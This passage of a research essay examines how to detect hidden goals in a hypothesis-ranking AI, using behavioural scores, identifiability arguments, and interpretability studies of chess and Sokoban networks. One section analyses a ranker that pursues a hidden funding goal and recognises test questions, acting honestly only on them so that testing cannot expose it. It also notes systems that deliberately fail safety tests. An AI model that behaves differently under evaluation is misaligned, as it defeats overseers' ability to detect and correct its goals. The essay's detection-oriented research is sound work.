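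The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall the model's towers would be if it always estimated that accurately, and compared the results with the towers it built. No model fully used its abilities on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

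For a ranker, the subtasks could be judging how well the evidence fits each explanation, estimating the priors and combining the two. Suppose its results on these imply that it could put the true explanation first 78% of the time, but it does so only 68% of the time. With a baseline of 50%, its goal-directedness score for accuracy is (68 − 50) / (78 − 50), or 0.64. Unlike MEG, this score would show whether poor rankings come from low ability or something else.

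The block experiments measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but a designer also worries about goals that nobody gave the ranker. The same formula can measure one such goal, getting explanation A funded. If the laboratory funds the top explanation, any ranker can get A funded by putting it first, so the best possible rate is 100%. With balanced evidence, an honest ranker scores 0, one that always puts A first scores 1, and one that does so on a fifth of questions scores 0.2.

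### Many goals fit the same outputs

All four tests collect more behaviour, but more behaviour alone doesn't identify a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the reasoning process that turns the goal into actions).

For example, a ranker might rank A above B when the laboratory funds the top explanation, and B above A when it funds the runner-up. This naturally suggests that the ranker wants A funded, but one that wanted B funded and always mistook each rule for the other would do the same. The designer could ask the ranker separately which explanation each rule would fund, but would still have to assume that it uses the same understanding when it ranks.

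If we could assume a system always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments would reveal its goal, apart from differences that don't affect its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails if the system may be irrational in unknown ways. An observer then has to add assumptions that observation can't supply. The four tests assume that the ranker understands the descriptions, believes them and usually acts for its goal rather than against it. These assumptions are fairly modest and reasonable for most networks, but a designer should state them.

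### A ranker that recognises the test

The assumption most likely to fail is that the ranker behaves the same way in a test as in use. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a hidden goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, to serve that goal. The second and fourth tests are especially easy to recognise as tests because they give the ranker information about how people will use its scores. Small problems with exact posteriors also look unlike ordinary scientific questions.

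A goal is much harder to find if the ranker recognises some of the test questions as tests. Suppose a ranker would put A first on a fifth of questions regardless of the evidence and follow the evidence on the rest. With balanced evidence, it puts A first 60% of the time, and about 100 questions are enough to place that rate two standard errors above 50%. If it recognises 90% of the test questions and follows the evidence on all of those, the rate falls to 51%, and the designer needs about 10,000 questions. If it recognises every test question, no number of them will distinguish it from a ranker that always follows the evidence.

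## What would its internals have to show to change the verdict?

If a ranker can detect every test question, its outputs may never reveal a goal, but a designer can still inspect how it computes each answer.

Very different computations can produce the same rankings. In the laboratory example, one ranker might look up a stored answer for each test result, and another might calculate the posterior and sort by it. A third might be a planner, which predicts what each ranking would lead to and chooses the best. It values accuracy, plus a bonus of 0.5 if A gets funded. All three follow the evidence when the test is right 80% of the time, but their rankings differ if the test's accuracy changes and their input mentions the change.

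| How the ranker works | Test right 80% of the time | 60% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a stored answer | Follows the evidence | Follows the evidence | Reverses the evidence |
| Calculates the posterior | Follows the evidence | Follows the evidence | Follows the evidence |
| Plans, with a bonus for funding A | Follows the evidence | Always puts A first | Follows the evidence |

A designer who ran the 60% test would detect the planner from its outputs alone. But nobody can test every condition, and knowing how a ranker works shows which ones are worth testing.

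### What the four measures register

The intentional stance, the agents-and-devices comparison and MEG are all applied to a ranker's outputs on some set of questions. If those questions use only the 80% test, each gives the same verdict for all three rankers. The definitions in Virgo and colleagues and in Biehl and Virgo refer to internal states, but under them every ranker that answers each question separately has consistent beliefs.

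The causal definition also compares outputs, but these include outputs nobody has observed. A designer who understands the internals can predict some of the unobserved ones. For example, if no information about the funding rule can reach the scores, a new funding rule won't change the scores.

Internals can also affect the agents-and-devices comparison through its prior. An observer who found a part of the network that calculates the posterior could reasonably start with odds favouring a device.

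### Four findings, from weak to strong

For a question whose answer is already settled, such as whether A or B is true, these findings would count towards an outcome goal:

1. **The ranker represents how people will use its scores.** This is weak evidence. If the input mentions that the laboratory funds the top explanation, the network will probably carry that fact along with the rest of the text, whether or not it affects the scores.
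2. **The ranker represents what alternative scores would lead to.** For example, its activations (the numbers its units compute while it answers) might encode that A gets the money if it comes first and B gets it otherwise. The posterior doesn't depend on any of this, so a designer should ask why the network computes it.
3. **The ranker compares those outcomes.** Some internal quantity is consistently higher for whichever ranking gets A funded.
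4. **Altering the comparison changes the scores.** The designer edits the activations so that the runner-up appears to get the money, and A drops to second place although the evidence is the same.

The last finding would change the causal verdict to "agent with an outcome goal", provided the modeller treats the edited activations as the ranker's information about the laboratory. It would also raise the prior weight of that goal in the agents-and-devices comparison and make the intentional stance more useful for predicting new cases. The MEG score on the original questions would stay the same, but the designer would know to recalculate it on closer questions, where the bonus affects the ranking.

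### Decoding is weaker evidence than intervening

Researchers usually find out what a network represents by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may even compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations.

Arghal and colleagues encountered this gap with their language model in a grid. They trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe got 39.1%. The decoded maps were imprecise about walls but roughly right about the positions of the model and the goal.

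On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but was mistaken about the layout. Another probe identified the model's next move 66.5% of the time from activations after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time from activations before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, so the probes probably weren't solving the maze themselves.

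Arghal and colleagues then tried activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input. They used grids in which the model or the goal had moved, which changed the right move. Patching any one of three layers changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but that is close to showing the model another grid. The information was easy to read, but they couldn't find a particular place where it controlled the move.

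An intervention can fail because the network stores the information in several places, so a failure doesn't prove that the information is unused. A successful intervention needs a control, because a large enough disturbance can change almost any output. As a control, Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from grids with the same best move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

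### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had more success with interventions in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that gives each legal move a probability in a single pass, without the engine's usual search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version didn't, and looked for signs of the player's move after next.

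The network has separate activations for each square of the board. In its tenth layer, patching the square where that later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the patch, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

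Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A probe could predict where the later move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

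So the network represents a future move, and its output depends on that representation. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as the third finding on the list requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network weighs alternative lines against each other, using 609 puzzles in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as such weighing would predict, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The study also shows why decoding isn't enough, since probes could read the opponent's replies but patching gave no clear evidence that the network used them.

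### Planning in Sokoban

The strongest evidence of a comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

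Bush and colleagues used probes to read which way the network would later move and push the boxes. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some levels, the decoded plans showed the network dropping a route that turned out to be blocked and forming a longer one.

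They then tried to change the network's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They modified its activations by adding the directions that the probes had learned, marking the short route as unused and pointing towards the long one.

| Edit to the third layer | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
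|---|---|---|
| Directions from trained probes | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random directions of similar size | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them is strong. The evidence that it evaluates them rests mainly on examples.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled in much of that step for a network of the same design. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that record where boxes and the player will go. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts back paths that run into obstacles. Erasing the contents of 59 of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

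When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for the suppression. This is close to the third and fourth findings on the list, since they located a comparison between plans and changed its result by removing those connections.

Their work also shows how a probe can mislead. They forced a different player move in 53.2% of cases by reading the channels directly, compared with 20.7% using probes from earlier work. The probes had given some weight to other channels that merely tended to be active at the same time.

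### A correct calculation can lose to a habit

Even an algorithm that affects the output may not determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, re-examined the Leela chess network and found 8,648 puzzles that it solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. In 97.0% of them, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

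Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

A designer could therefore find an accurate posterior inside a ranker whose scores don't follow it. The mismatch might come from a bias towards short explanations or from a preference for funding A, and finding the posterior wouldn't tell the designer which. A ranker might also compare funding outcomes in one part of the network while a later part doesn't use the result, so the fourth finding requires an effect on the final scores.

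### What carries over to a network that only scores

None of these networks is a hypothesis ranker. The language model and the Sokoban network choose actions one after another, and their plans are mostly sequences of their own later moves. A ranker that answers each question separately has no later moves to plan, so the closest equivalent to a plan would be a prediction of what people will do with its answer.

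The chess network is more similar to a ranker. According to Jenner and colleagues, its developers trained it by supervised learning on the results of searches run by an earlier model. In effect, it learned to match a set of probabilities, as a ranker does. Training a network to match probabilities can therefore produce look-ahead even if nobody rewards it for winning.

But looking ahead helped the chess network in training, because the right probabilities depended on what would happen later in the game. Whether A or B is true doesn't depend on whom the laboratory will fund, so modeling the laboratory wouldn't similarly help a ranker trained on such questions. The ranker might still learn to model it from other questions, especially ones about how people react to forecasts.

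A network can also use a plan to make a prediction without choosing an action. The Sokoban network has a separate output that predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If a forecaster did something similar, a designer would find a plan inside it, even though its output was only a forecast.

The methods carry over more easily than the results, because probes and patching need only a network's activations. A designer would have to replace chess moves with explanations and future positions with funding decisions. Knowing what to look for would be harder, because researchers can work out a good plan from the exact rules of chess or Sokoban, but nobody has exact rules for how a real laboratory responds to a ranking.

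### Searching for explanations is not planning to have an effect

A network that ranks hypotheses well may need to search. To judge whether rain explains wet grass, it has to compare rain with sprinklers and other causes. For a harder question, it might extend several partial explanations, drop those that conflict with the evidence and compare the rest. Its internals could then look much like the Sokoban planner's, with alternatives, a value for each and a way of selecting among them.

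The network is searching over explanations if an explanation's value rises when it fits the evidence better, and planning over effects if a ranking's value depends on what people will do after reading it. To test which it is doing, the designer can give the ranker the same evidence under the two funding rules, as before, and patch activations from one run into the other. If the ranker values explanations only by their fit to the evidence, its scores should not change. If the values of A and B swap, information about the laboratory is affecting the comparison.

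Some honest answers require a model of consequences. The estimator in the Scientist AI's guardrail has to predict what harm an action would cause, so it should represent the outcomes of actions and may well compare them. A ranker that explains why a laboratory funded A has to represent the laboratory's goal, but this doesn't give the ranker that goal. In both cases, the designer should check whether the predicted effects of the ranker's own answer change that answer when the truth doesn't depend on what the ranker answers.

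If the truth does depend on the answer, as with the bank run, the ranker has to predict the effect of its own answer to find a self-consistent one. This prediction is harmless. The warning sign would be if the ranker compared the self-consistent answers by how good their outcomes are for A.

### Scoring goals over hidden states

MacDermott and colleagues hope to connect MEG to this kind of work by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states (its internal activations) as input. They leave the method to future work, but the laboratory example shows how it might help and where it could fail.

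A ranker's hidden state comes before its ranking, so the ranking can't affect it. A utility function of the hidden state alone would therefore give a score of zero. The utility function has to combine the hidden state with something the ranking affects, such as the funding.

Suppose a ranker misreads the test result on a fifth of questions but always puts first the explanation its internal estimate favours. It scores 0.19 for accuracy when judged by the real posterior. It scores 0.69, the maximum, if the utility is instead 1 whenever the laboratory funds the explanation that the internal estimate favours. The second score separates mistaken beliefs from how the ranker acts on them, much as the decoded maps did for the language model.

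The risk is that a rich enough class of utility functions fits anything. If a hidden state has 4,000 numbers, a weighted sum of them can usually match any pattern of rankings on up to 4,000 questions. A utility function built from that sum would give the maximum score to any ranker that never answers at random.

Testing the utility function on new questions would expose an accidental fit, unless the hidden state comes from the last layer. A typical network chooses its answer by taking a weighted sum of that layer, so the same weights provide a utility function that fits every new ranking. Because the last layer nearly contains the ranking, this fit only repeats the earlier result that every fixed rule looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs.

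Leaving the system's actions out of the utility function isn't enough here, because the last layer reintroduces them. Penalising complicated utility functions helps more, because specifying 4,000 weights takes a long description. A designer could also train a probe on an earlier layer to predict the truth instead of the ranking, use its output as the internal estimate, and then check by intervention that the ranking depends on that estimate.

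### Is there a goal inside to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt both kinds of method. They raise objections about how finely to specify a goal and how to model other agents. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so its movements can't show whether it wanted to end up there. Similarly, if the laboratory always funded A, no ranking could show whether the ranker wanted A funded.

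Internal evidence gives a partial answer. A network might compute which explanation gets the money and prefer A, even when that preference has no effect. The designer could confirm the preference by changing the laboratory so that the ranking has an effect again.

Their objections to internal methods are harder to answer. The same goal might take completely different forms in different networks, so a probe that recognises it in one could fail in another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

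That conclusion seems too strong. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have distinguished the two groups, so the weights must have contained the information in a form the classifiers couldn't use. Raw weights are also hard to classify, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the outputs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result, though both linear and non-linear ones failed.

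A designer who wants to check one ranker doesn't need a signature that works for every network, either. The chess and Sokoban studies each tested what the activations did in a particular network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks trained from different random starts, so some of the results generalise.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. A ranker might likewise learn to favour hypotheses its readers approve of, without representing funding at all. Searching its activations for "funding" would then miss the goal. The designer would have to look for anything about the readers that changes the scores, then vary approval and funding separately to see which one the scores track.

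A system may not represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task instead of the goal. The Sokoban network's preference for short paths is similar. Its training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of path length in the path channels. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Their intervention revealed a preference that would not have appeared in a list of the network's representations.

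Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe systems over time in realistic simulations, which doesn't require defining the goal in advance. However, a simulation still provides only behavioural evidence, so a ranker that detected the simulation could pass it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. For a ranker, those assumptions include which consequences to look for and which activations to treat as its information about those consequences.
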